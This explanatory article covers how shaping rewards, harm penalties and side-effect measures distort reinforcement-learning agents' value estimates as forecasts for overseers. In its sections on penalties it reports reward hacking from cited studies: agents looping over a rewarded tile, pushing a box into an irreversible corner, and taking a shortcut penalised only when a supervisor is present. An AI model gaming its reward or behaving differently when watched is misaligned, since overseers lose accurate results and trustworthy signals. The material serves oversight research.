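# How safety-modified objectives distort an agent's own value estimates

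## What a value estimate measures, and what changes when the objective changes

A value estimate is a trained agent's numerical prediction of how much reward it will collect from its present situation onward. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring more reward. Agents use the estimate mainly to choose between actions. It is also useful to the people who supervise them, because a low estimate can be a sign that a task is about to go wrong.

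Safety measures can change what an agent's value estimate measures. Designers add shaping rewards that speed up learning, penalties for unwanted behaviour, indifference terms that remove a reason to resist shutdown, and KL penalties for straying from a reference policy. Some learning methods leave interruptions out of the estimate, and others deliberately lower it where data are scarce. As a result, even an agent that learns perfectly can compute a value that differs from the outcome its overseer wants to forecast.

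### States, rewards and returns

At each time step the agent is in a state s, a description of its situation, and takes an action a. Its policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The world moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward r, a single number. The return G is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

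G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the return finite in tasks that never end, and it favours early rewards, which encourages agents to reach them sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

V(s) is the average return an agent gets from state s if it follows its policy. Q(s, a) is the average return if it first takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. The difference Q(s, a) − V(s) is the action's advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.

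A robot has to deliver a parcel. A successful delivery earns 10, a failure earns 0, and there are no other rewards and no discount (γ = 1). From the depot, the robot can take route A, which succeeds 90% of the time, or route B, which succeeds 80% of the time. So Q(depot, A) is 9 and Q(depot, B) is 8. V(depot) depends on the policy. It is 9 if the robot always takes route A, and 8.5 if it picks between them by tossing a fair coin.

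An overseer can divide any of these numbers by ten to get the chance of success. This works only because delivery is the sole reward and is undiscounted. If γ is 0.99 and the reward arrives after ten steps, the value of route A drops to about 8.1, although the robot delivers as often as before.

### How a critic learns

The critic, or value head, is the part of the system that outputs the estimate. In the simplest method, it moves its estimate a little toward the actual return after each trip. Suppose the estimate for route A starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way each time. One success raises it to 1, and a second raises it to 1.9. Near 9, the changes balance on average, because nine trips in ten succeed and raise the estimate by 0.1 each, while the one that fails lowers it by 0.9.

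Many critics do not wait for the end. They rely on the Bellman equation, which states that the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the state that follows. After a step from s to s′ the update is

V(s) ← V(s) + η [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

where η is the learning rate and the bracket is the temporal-difference error. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, illustrates this error with a drive home. A driver expects the trip to take 30 minutes, meets roadworks after ten, and now expects another 35. The new total is 45 minutes, so the old forecast was 15 minutes short, and the driver can correct it without first getting home.

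Learning one estimate from another in this way, or bootstrapping, passes whatever affects a later state's estimate back to the estimates for earlier states. Suppose all failures on route A happen before a bridge, so that a robot on the bridge is certain to deliver and the bridge is worth 10. If the critic wrongly values the bridge at 6, its estimate for route A at the depot settles at 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Now suppose the critic makes no mistake, but a designer gives the robot a penalty of 4 for crossing. The bridge is then correctly worth 6, and the estimate for route A is again 5.4. A route that failed 46% of the time, with no penalty, would give the same figure. An overseer who sees only the depot estimate cannot tell whether it reflects a critic's error, a safety penalty or a dangerous road.

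Critics also differ in whose behaviour they evaluate. Two classic update rules for Q differ in a single term:

- SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) moves Q(s, a) toward r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent really takes next.
- Q-learning moves Q(s, a) toward r + γ max Q(s′, ·), the value of the best action available next, whether or not the agent takes it.

SARSA is on-policy, so its estimates approach the values of the policy the agent is following, including any random actions it takes to explore. Q-learning is off-policy, which means it can learn from data that another policy gathered, and its estimates approach the values of the best possible policy. Q-learning is guaranteed to reach those values when it uses a table with one entry per state and action, the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

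In a standard teaching example, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of -1, falling off gives -100, and the agent acts at random one time in ten. Q-learning learns the correct values for the shortest path, which runs along the edge, but an agent following those values sometimes falls off because of a random action. SARSA's values include the effect of random actions, so its agent learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. The Q-learning values are correct for an agent that has stopped exploring, but too high as a forecast of the next training run.

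### Which reward, which policy, which world

Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, made this dependence explicit. They treated a value function as the exact answer to a question about the future, and the agent's estimate as an approximate answer that is more accurate the closer it is to the exact one. Four choices define the question: the policy, the reward, a rule for when to stop counting rewards, and a final reward for the state where counting stops. Given these choices, the environment's dynamics determine the answer. In a game where a win earns +1 and a loss earns −1, the usual value function predicts the result. If every move instead earns 1 and the ending earns 0, the value function predicts how many moves remain. *Towards model-free RL algorithms that scale well with unstructured data* (2023) reduces the list to a signal, a discount and a policy.

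A value estimate predicts how much of a given reward an agent will collect under a given policy in a given world. The discount and the stopping rule count as part of the reward here, since they determine what goes into the total. A safety modification can change the reward, the policy or the world. A penalty changes the reward. An overseer who sometimes takes the controls changes the policy, because the agent no longer chooses every action. A learning method that discards interrupted episodes produces values for a world without interruptions.

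The division between policy and environment is partly a convention. One can count the overseer's interventions as part of the robot's policy or as part of its environment, and the calculation gives the same result. It is therefore simplest to keep policy and environment together when breaking an error into parts.

### The parts of the distortion

Call the reward that scores the outcome the overseer wants to forecast the task reward, R. Call the reward the agent actually trains on, safety terms included, the trained objective, R′. Let π and W be the policy and world that really produce the outcome, and π′ and W′ the ones that the estimate assumes. Write V(s; R, π, W) for the true average of reward R from state s under policy π in world W, and V̂(s) for the critic's output. The distortion is V̂(s) − V(s; R, π, W), and it splits exactly into three parts:

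- estimation error: V̂(s) − V(s; R′, π′, W′)
- objective gap: V(s; R′, π′, W′) − V(s; R, π′, W′)
- policy-and-world gap: V(s; R, π′, W′) − V(s; R, π, W)

Adding the three lines cancels the intermediate terms, so the split holds however large the errors are. Because averages add, the objective gap equals the value of R′ − R, the total that the agent expects to collect from the safety terms alone.

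Estimation error is the ordinary failure to learn the correct value, and it can grow without bound. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* reproduces a well-known example with seven states in which every reward is 0. The correct value is 0 everywhere and the critic can represent it, yet temporal-difference updates on off-policy data drive the critic's parameters to infinity.

In the depot example, suppose a designer subtracts 2 from the robot's reward for every trip. The robot trains in a simulator where route A succeeds 95% of the time, and training stops a little early, when its value estimate for route A is 7.2. The robot always takes route A.

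| Part | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | 7.2 − 7.5 | −0.3 |
| Objective gap | 7.5 − 9.5 | −2.0 |
| Policy-and-world gap | 9.5 − 9.0 | +0.5 |
| Distortion | 7.2 − 9.0 | −1.8 |

The parts of the distortion can offset each other. If the charge had been 0.2 instead of 2, with the same shortfall in learning, the estimate would have been exactly 9, correct by accident. More training would then have made the estimate worse, since a fully trained critic would output 9.3. The size of each part also depends somewhat on the order of the steps. For example, if the charge applied only to failed trips, it would lower the average return half as much in the simulator, where 5% of trips fail, as on the real road, where 10% do. The total distortion is the same in either order.

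A value estimate has to be compared with an average over many trips. A single trip yields either 10 or 0, so even a perfect estimate of 9 never matches one. Over 100 deliveries on route A, the average still has a standard error of 0.3, so an overseer needs a fairly long record to detect a small distortion.

Researchers have worked out how far some of these gaps can reach. The simulation lemma, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents as a comparison of one policy's value in two decision problems, covers differences in reward and in dynamics. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives its original form. With rewards between 0 and 1, a per-step reward error of at most ε_R and a transition error of at most ε_T, the two values differ by no more than

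ε_R / (1 − γ) + γε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

For γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. A reward error of 0.01 can shift the value by 1, while a transition error of 0.01 could shift it by as much as 49.5. The 49.5 is a loose upper bound because, as the same paper points out, the formula counts more misplaced probability over long horizons than is possible.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes that reward error is mild compared with error about the world. That holds for small errors in a learned reward, but safety terms are as large as designers choose to make them. A penalty of 4 on a parcel worth 10, for example, is a large change. The survey also gives a version of the lemma with a separate term for the distance between the policy under evaluation and the one that collected the data. In practice, the two kinds of mismatch make each other worse. The proof in *On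 Training in Imagination* (2026), which deals with deterministic worlds, shows how this happens. Once the simulated state has drifted away from the real one, the same policy picks different actions in each, and the paths separate further.

Sometimes the overseer sees only the value the agent reports, not V̂ itself. The sum then has a fourth part, the reporting gap, which is the reported number minus the computed one. If the robot above displays "8" while its critic computes 7.2, the reporting gap is +0.8 and the distortion of the report is −1.0. The gap is hard to measure in a language model that has no critic to compare the report with. Roitman notes that GRPO, a common training method, removes the critic.

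Even a value estimate with zero distortion is only guaranteed to be a good forecast of R. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes the designer's true preferences over outcomes from the proxy reward that an agent optimises, and argues that the preferences are too complex to write down exactly. The paper is concerned with what a very capable agent does with a flawed proxy, but the same flaw also limits what a forecast of R can tell us. If R gives 10 whenever a parcel lands on the right doorstep, a perfectly calibrated estimate of 9 still counts parcels that arrive broken.

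### Ranking, comparing and forecasting

How much a distortion matters depends on how the value estimate is used. The least demanding use is ranking the actions available in one state. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that if no estimate is off by more than ε, the agent still picks the best action whenever its true lead over the runner-up exceeds 2ε, and otherwise loses at most 2ε. Route A leads route B by 1, so errors below 0.5 cannot change the robot's choice. An error of any size also leaves the choice unchanged if both routes share it. For example, subtracting 5 from each value gives 4 and 3, which keeps route A ahead.

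Comparing states requires the error to be the same across states as well. Suppose the company has a second depot, from which the best route succeeds 70% of the time and is worth 7. The parcel should leave from the first depot, where the best route is worth 9. If a safety term adds 3 to every estimate at the second depot, the robot still chooses the right route from each depot, but the second depot now appears to be worth 10, so a dispatcher who trusts the estimates picks the wrong depot.

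To forecast an outcome, the overseer needs the absolute size of each estimate to be correct, in units of task reward. If every estimate at both depots were 5 lower, all the rankings and comparisons would stay the same, but a delivery with a 90% chance of success would look like one with a 40% chance.

Accurate forecasts therefore imply accurate comparisons and rankings, but not the reverse. This matters because training mostly rewards accurate ranking. Sutton and colleagues observe that practitioners often estimate a value function solely to improve the policy, and for that purpose adding the same amount to every estimate is harmless. When a robot reliably picks the better of two routes, its overseer learns that it can rank them, but very little about whether its estimate of 9 means nine deliveries in ten.

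## Reward shaping: estimates shifted by a known amount

Reward shaping means adding extra rewards to a task so that an agent learns it faster. The best-known form, potential-based shaping, lowers the estimates of all actions in a state by the same amount, which differs from state to state. The agent therefore still picks the right action in each state, but its estimates no longer predict the outcome.

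### Why designers add rewards

Many tasks give a reward only at the end. In DoorKey, a small grid puzzle, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square before it earns anything. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, trained agents on an 8×8 version for 3,000 episodes. Without extra rewards, the agents solved it 2.3% of the time. An agent that starts by acting at random rarely reaches the goal, so it rarely gets the reward it has to learn from. A bonus for picking up the key gives it an earlier signal.

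A careless bonus can change which behaviour earns the most reward. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around the starting point. In Klassen's simpler numerical example, every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and each move toward the goal gives an extra 3. A move forward and a move back together give 2 − 1 = 1, so without discounting an agent can earn more by going back and forth forever than by finishing.

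### The potential-based form

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of bonus that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a potential Φ(s), a number that usually expresses how promising the state looks. On top of the task reward, each move from s to s′ then earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a more promising state earns a bonus, and moving back incurs a penalty of about the same size. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each step toward the goal, so a step forward earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back earns −1 − 3 = −4. The two steps total −2, the same as before shaping.

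The same cancellation works along a whole trip. If the trip passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). Every later potential cancels in the same way except the last, which leaves

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the trip ends in a state with potential 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). The same is true of a trip that never ends, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, because the discount shrinks the first term to nothing. The agent cannot change this total, since it is already in s₀. Averaging over trips gives, for any policy,

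V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s)

where the primes mark values under the shaped reward. Shaping thus creates an objective gap of exactly −Φ(s). Because the equations hold for every policy and not only the best one, a policy that falls slightly short under one reward falls short by the same amount under the other.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward can make a worse policy come out best if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) showed in *Calculus on MDPs* that this holds even if the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, provided that different actions could lead to the different possible next states. They compare shaping to a conservative force such as gravity, where the energy a path requires depends only on its start and end points.

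### Reading a shifted estimate

For the delivery robot in the earlier example, route A is worth 9 and route B is worth 8. If the depot has a potential of 6, a fully trained critic outputs 3 for route A and 2 for route B. Route A still leads by 1, so the robot still takes it.

Now suppose the robot can take a wrong turn into a side street, from which it delivers only half the time. The side street is worth 5, and the designer has given it a potential of 1.

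| State | Value in task reward | Potential | Shaped estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot (route A) | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Side street | 5 | 1 | 4 |

When the robot takes the wrong turn, its estimate rises from 3 to 4 while its chance of delivering falls from 90% to 50%, so an overseer who waits for a falling estimate gets no warning. The loss appears in the reward instead, because the wrong turn earns 1 − 6 = −5. Adding the change in the estimate gives −5 + 4 − 3 = −4, which is the true loss. The robot learns from this sum, the temporal-difference error, so it still learns correctly even though its estimate rises. The estimates also fail as forecasts, because dividing them by ten gives 30% at the depot and 40% in the side street. An overseer who knows Φ can correct the forecasts by adding Φ back to each estimate before dividing.

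The problem gets worse as the shaping gets better. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the best choice of Φ should in principle be V*, the value of the best policy. Each best action then earns a shaped reward of 0 and every other action earns less, so the agent can recognise a good move at once. But a perfect agent's estimate is then 0 in every state, whether it is at the depot, in the side street or in a ditch from which it can never deliver.

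With this potential, an imperfect agent's estimate measures how far it falls short of the best policy. A robot that chooses its route by tossing a coin has a value of 8.5 at the depot, so its shaped value is 8.5 − 9 = −0.5. The shaped value doesn't show how likely the parcel is to arrive.

Designers rarely know V*, but they try to approximate it. Klassen describes a grid experiment from the 1999 paper in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time. The potential of a square was minus its distance to the goal, divided by 0.8. A square eight steps away has a potential of −10, which is roughly its real value, so its shaped estimate is close to 0, like that of a square next to the goal. The experiment also used half this potential, which would leave about half of the real value in the estimate.

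### Identical behaviour, different values

A designer can give an agent the same hints without changing its reward by using Φ as the starting values in its table. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) proves that the agent learns the same way with either method.

The proof compares two Q-learning agents that have the same experiences. The shaped agent receives the shaping rewards and starts with values Q₀(s, a). The unshaped agent receives only the task reward and starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Suppose both agents have so far changed their entries by equal amounts, so the unshaped agent's entries are still higher by Φ. After the next step, the shaped agent's error is

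r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

The unshaped agent gets no shaping reward, but its estimates are higher than the shaped agent's by Φ(s′) for the next state and Φ(s) for the current state. These differences add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its error, which is the same amount the shaping reward adds to the shaped agent's error. Both agents therefore make the same update, and by induction this holds at every step.

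With a learning rate of 0.1 and a potential of 6 at the depot, the shaped robot's estimate for route A starts at 0. A successful trip earns it 10 − 6 = 4 and raises the estimate to 0.4. The unshaped robot's estimate starts at 6, and the same trip earns it 10 and raises the estimate to 6.4. After long training, the estimates average 3 and 9. The robots choose routes in the same way under any rule that depends only on the differences between action values. Wiewiora notes that this includes almost all rules in use, such as always taking the best action, taking the best action with occasional random moves, and softmax, which picks better actions with higher probability. No one could tell the robots apart by watching them drive, but dividing their estimates by ten gives 30% for the shaped robot and 90% for the unshaped one.

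The unshaped robot uses the potential only as an initial estimate, which experience overwrites, whereas the shaped robot's objective includes it permanently. Wiewiora recommends initialization over shaping when the states are discrete, because it is simpler. Initialization also leaves the final estimates undistorted. But a designer cannot easily set a neural network's starting output for every state, and Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* against assuming that initialization and shaping remain equivalent for such networks.

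Whether shaping helps also depends on the agent's starting values. Müller and Kudenko trained agents on a 25×25 grid with Φ = V*, the supposedly ideal potential. Agents whose values started at −1 or 1 did not converge within 100,000 steps. Those that started at 0 learned quickly but took much longer to become stable, and shifting their starting values by 0.01 fixed this delay.

To correct a poor match, they add a constant, b/(γ − 1), to the potential of every state except the final ones. This adds b to every reward until the last step. They tested it on Mountain Car, where a car must rock its way out of a valley and receives a reward of −1 at each step. The most reliable setting was b = 1, which cancels that −1. With γ = 0.99, this setting lowers the potentials by 100 and so raises the estimates by 100. True values in this task lie between −100 and 0, so the shift is as large as their whole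 range.

### Endings and changing potentials

The derivation assumed that the last state has a potential of 0. If it does not, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and as *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) points out, an agent can influence that term through its effect on where the episode ends. Suppose the robot can give up at the customer's gate, which ends the trip without a delivery, and the designer has left the gate with a potential of 9.5. Giving up earns 9.5 − 6 = 3.5, while route A earns 3 on average, so the robot learns to stop at the gate. The shaped value is now V(s) − Φ(s) plus the average discounted potential of the final state, so the current state's potential alone no longer determines the shift.

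Time limits can cause the same problem. In another grid experiment by Müller and Kudenko, each step gave a reward of −1, γ was 0.95 and training cut episodes off after 250 steps. Cancelling the step penalty requires a constant of about −20 in the potentials, so resetting the potential to 0 at the cut-off can add a bonus of up to about 20. Some runs learned the task very quickly, but others got stuck returning to a square where an earlier episode had run out of time.

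Setting all final potentials to 0 restores the guarantee, but when the goal is the only source of reward, every failed attempt from the same start then has the same return, however close the agent came to the goal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) therefore keeps non-zero final potentials, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

Potentials may also change during training. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the best policies stay the same if each move uses the value of Φ(s) when the agent leaves s and the value of Φ(s′) when it arrives at s′. The shift in the estimates then changes with the potential. If the depot's potential drops from 6 to 4, the correct estimate for route A rises from 3 to 5 even though the road is the same, and the critic needs time to learn the new value.

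Bahrpeyma identifies two limits to this result. First, many agents learn from stored records of past moves, and the potentials no longer cancel if a program updates the arrival potential in a record but keeps the old departure potential. Updating both is sound at any one moment, but each update gives the agent a new learning problem. Second, when potentials depend on the agent's own policy or value estimates, the proof covers only a larger problem whose states include the agent's internals, so it does not show that the best policies for the original task remain the best.

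A potential can depend on the action as well as the state. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the shaped value is then Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the ranking of actions within a state can change. If route A has a value of 9 and a potential of 7, and route B has a value of 8 and a potential of 5, the shaped estimates are 2 and 3. The robot has to add the potentials back before it chooses, or it will take the worse route.

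### Potentials from learned models

Designers can now have a model produce the potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) used small vision-language models, which process both images and text, to pick which of two images from a robot-arm task was closer to the goal. They trained a network on these choices, scaled its output to between 0 and 0.9, and used it as the potential, which they set to 0 for final states.

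The answers were 48% to 75% accurate across seven tasks, where always choosing the first image would score 49.5%. Agents still learned faster than with the task reward alone, although only slightly in the two tasks where the answers were no better than chance. For comparison, the researchers added the output of a network trained on such answers directly to the task reward, without the potential form. This helped in two of five tasks but led to poor policies in the other three. In a further test, agents with the potential form still learned the task when every answer was deliberately false.

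Bad potentials thus do little harm to the final policy, but they directly shift the value estimate. The harm is small in this design because the shift is at most 0.9, while an arm that holds the object in place earns 1 at every step. But the shift changes each time the network retrains.

The shift can matter more in a language model. In *Length Value Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict how much text a model has yet to write. With l tokens (words or pieces of words) remaining, the network's target is −(1 − γˡ), which is close to −1 when many tokens remain and close to 0 near the end. They propose using the network's output as a potential that would reward progress toward finishing, and contrast this with a length penalty, which changes the objective. The network should stay frozen while the policy trains, since the guarantee assumes a fixed potential. They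 did not test the proposal in reinforcement learning, but its effect on a critic is easy to work out.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.999 and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. One partial answer has 100 tokens to go and a 70% chance of being correct, and another has 1,000 tokens to go and a 40% chance. Without shaping, their discounted values are 0.63 and 0.15. Subtracting the potentials, −0.10 and −0.63, raises these values to 0.73 and 0.78. The answer more likely to be wrong now has the higher estimate, although the model's choice of next token is unchanged.

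### Bonuses without a potential

Rewards for individual steps can look like potential differences when they are not. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) trained language models to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Every step of a successful proof scored 1. In a failed proof, steps before the first error scored −0.05 and later ones scored −0.1. With 64 attempts per problem, one model solved 59.2% of a standard test set, compared with 57.9% when training rewarded only the final result.

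Kim and Yun show that the scores along any one proof attempt can be written as differences in a potential, by setting the potential to 0 at the end and working backwards. They do not claim a guarantee from this, because a real potential has only one value per state, and two attempts at the same theorem can require different starting values. For example, a successful four-step proof requires a starting potential of −4, while a failed attempt whose first error is in the third step requires +0.3.

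When a bonus isn't derived from a potential function, the shift in the value estimate depends on what the agent plans to do. If the delivery robot earns 0.1 for each step it spends near the customer's house, an estimate of 9 could come from delivering nine parcels in ten or from loitering there for 90 steps. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar case, in which a soccer robot's rewards for touching the ball outweigh its reward for scoring.

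Reward code written by language models often lets small rewards pile up over an episode. Wang and colleagues found this when they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to write bonuses for grid puzzles. In a puzzle about avoiding lava, success fell from 64.4% without bonuses to 38.2% with the model's first attempt. Letting the model revise its code after short training runs helped in other puzzles, and success in the 8×8 DoorKey task reached 97.6%. Part of the gain came from the list of common mistakes in the revision prompt. When the model had the same guidance for its first attempt, none of six comparisons showed a statistically reliable benefit from revision.

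Their program flags a reward function when the average shaped return is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time. A well-trained critic would estimate a high value for such an agent. The program detects the mismatch only because it also counts how often the agent reaches the goal.

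## Penalties, constraints and auxiliary objectives: several quantities in one number

A penalty for harm lowers an agent's value estimate by the amount of harm the agent expects to cause. That amount depends on the agent's policy and environment, whereas potential-based shaping shifts the estimate by a number the designer chose. With the penalty included, the estimate combines success and harm, so a low value can mean either a poor chance of success or a high risk of damage.

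### Success and harm in one estimate

Suppose each step has a cost c as well as a reward, and the agent trains on R′ = R − λc, where λ sets how much task reward a unit of cost is worth. Because averages add,

Q′(s, a) = Q_R(s, a) − λQ_C(s, a)

where Q_R is the expected task reward and Q_C is the expected total cost. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) trains a single critic on a reward of this form.

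In the delivery example, suppose the robot breaks a vase on half its trips along route A, at a penalty of 4. Route B has no vase. Route A is now worth 9 − 0.5 × 4 = 7 and route B is still worth 8, so the robot switches to route B. That may be just what the designer wanted, but the 7 no longer means a 70% chance of delivery. Three very different routes would give the same estimate:

| Deliveries that succeed | Trips that break a vase | Estimate |
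|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 7 |
| 90% | 50% | 7 |
| 100% | 75% | 7 |

From the estimate alone, an overseer can conclude only that the delivery rate is between 70% and 100% and the breakage rate is between 0% and 75%.

The estimate also covers only future harm. If a broken vase does not affect the delivery, the robot's estimate is 9 once it has passed the vase, whether or not the vase survived. An overseer watching the estimate would see it rise from 7 to 9 just after the damage, and the penalty of 4 would appear only in the reward.

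An agent can also score well on a penalized objective while failing the task. In *RLVP* (2026), agents trained on a penalty without an outcome reward ended with zero task success in every run, because an agent that does nothing useful can avoid every penalty. A perfect critic would give an agent that avoids every penalty a value of 0, the highest value that objective allows.

### A score the agent does not see

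Designers add penalties because the reward for a task usually leaves something out. In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) made this omission measurable by building small grid puzzles with two scores, a reward that the agent observes and a hidden performance function that also reflects safety. If the overseer wants to forecast the hidden score, that score is the task reward R, and the observed reward is the trained objective R′. The distortion in a perfect critic's estimates is then the difference between the two scores.

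In one puzzle, a box blocks the agent's direct path to a goal. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 at each step. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't retrieve it, which subtracts 10 from the hidden score but doesn't affect the observed score. This route therefore has an observed score of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while a slightly longer route that leaves the box retrievable scores 43 on both. A perfect critic of the observed score, without discounting, would value the harmful route at 45 and the safe one at 43.

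Leike and colleagues trained two standard agents, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps. Both earned high rewards but performed poorly on the hidden score in four puzzles, including this one. In a boat race, they moved back and forth over one rewarded tile instead of completing laps. The researchers expected these failures, since neither algorithm can learn about the hidden score.

Language models show the same gap. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the puzzles to text. One puzzle has a shortcut that always lowers the hidden score by 30, but lowers the observed reward by 30 only when a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 observed and 13.39 hidden. They also trained smaller Qwen models on the observed reward. These models started near the bottom on both scores, with no comparable gap, but after training the largest reached about 40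 observed and 25 hidden. In the boat race, it reached about 22 observed and 0 hidden. Completing laps would have earned about 50 hidden. The training method, GRPO, has no critic, but a critic trained on the same observed reward would have the same gap in its estimates.

A good hidden score can also be accidental. In a puzzle about interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a hidden score of 41.27 and an observed score of −1.64 because it misidentified the tile that shuts the agent down as an item to collect.

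In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026), language models revised their own written instructions after each round of attempts. In the box puzzle, models that considered only the observed reward typically ended with an observed reward of 45 and a hidden one of 35. Those that also received a yes-or-no warning after each dangerous step ended with 43 on both. The warning did not reveal the size of the hidden penalty, but it gave the models information about harm separately from the reward.

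### Penalties for side effects

Designers can test an agent with a hidden score, but if they could write that score down in full, they would use it as the reward. Side-effect penalties are meant to cover what the reward leaves out without listing every possible harm. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts β·d from the reward at each step, where d measures how far the current state has moved from a baseline state and β sets the weight of the penalty.

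Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σ max(Reach(s′; x) − Reach(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, and the sum runs over all N states x. Without discounting, Reach is the highest probability of ever getting from one state to another. Suppose a house has ten possible states and the vase is intact in five of them. Once the robot breaks the vase, it can no longer reach those five, so d = 0.5. With β = 8, the penalty is 4.

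The choice of baseline can give the agent bad incentives:

- A starting-state baseline compares the present with the beginning of the episode. In a puzzle with a sushi conveyor belt, the agent took a dish off the belt to stop a person from eating it, since eating is irreversible.
- An inaction baseline compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. An agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt, then put it back to break, because the vase would have broken without the agent.
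- A stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. This avoided both problems.

The baseline also determines how long past harm lowers the estimate. Suppose the robot breaks the vase with five steps left, including the step that breaks it. An inaction baseline subtracts 4 at every step, or 20 in total. A stepwise baseline subtracts 4 only once, because the vase is already broken in every later comparison. So after the damage, the estimate stays low with an inaction baseline but recovers with a stepwise one.

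With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability led to the desired behaviour in the sushi, vase and box puzzles. The experiments used a perfect model of what would happen if the agent did nothing. For each penalty and puzzle, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the penalty weight β between 0.1 and 300 and chose the one that gave the best hidden score. A designer without that score would need another way to choose. The same side effect lowers the agent's value estimate 3,000 times as much at β = 300 as at β = 0.1, so an overseer who does not know β can learn little from the estimate.

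### Penalties made from the agent's own estimates

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measured side effects by how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn other rewards. Damage that interferes with what the designer really wanted, they argued, will usually interfere with many other goals too. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) works in four steps:

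1. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random.
2. The agent learns a separate Q-function, Qᵢ, for each of them.
3. For each action a, the agent compares Qᵢ(s, a) with Qᵢ(s, ∅), the value of doing nothing for one step, and adds up the absolute differences.
4. It divides the sum by a scale, such as the total value of doing nothing, multiplies by λ and subtracts the result from the reward.

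R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The penalty is calculated from value estimates, so any errors in them change the reward from which the main critic learns. Suppose the robot has two auxiliary rewards, λ is 10 and each route counts as one action. Doing nothing at the depot has auxiliary values of 6 and 4, while route A has values of 5 and 5. The differences add up to 2 and the scale is 10, so the penalty is 10 × 2 / 10 = 2 and the main estimate for route A is again 7.

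| Auxiliary values learned for route A | Sum of differences | Penalty | Main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 (correct) | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 and 5 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 and 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

An overestimate of 1 in an auxiliary value can raise or lower the main estimate, depending on which auxiliary value it is. In all three cases, the main critic may have learned its objective perfectly. The mistake is in the objective, so it belongs to the objective gap, and training only the main critic further will not remove it.

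Turner and colleagues proved that these errors disappear in the limit for tabular Q-learning with endless exploration. Their proof also shows that, before then, an auxiliary function's error can count twice, once for the action and once for doing nothing. By the simulation lemma, a reward error of δ per step can shift the main value by δ/(1 − γ), which is 250δ for their γ of 0.996. In their test episodes of up to 20 steps, the shift is at most 20δ.

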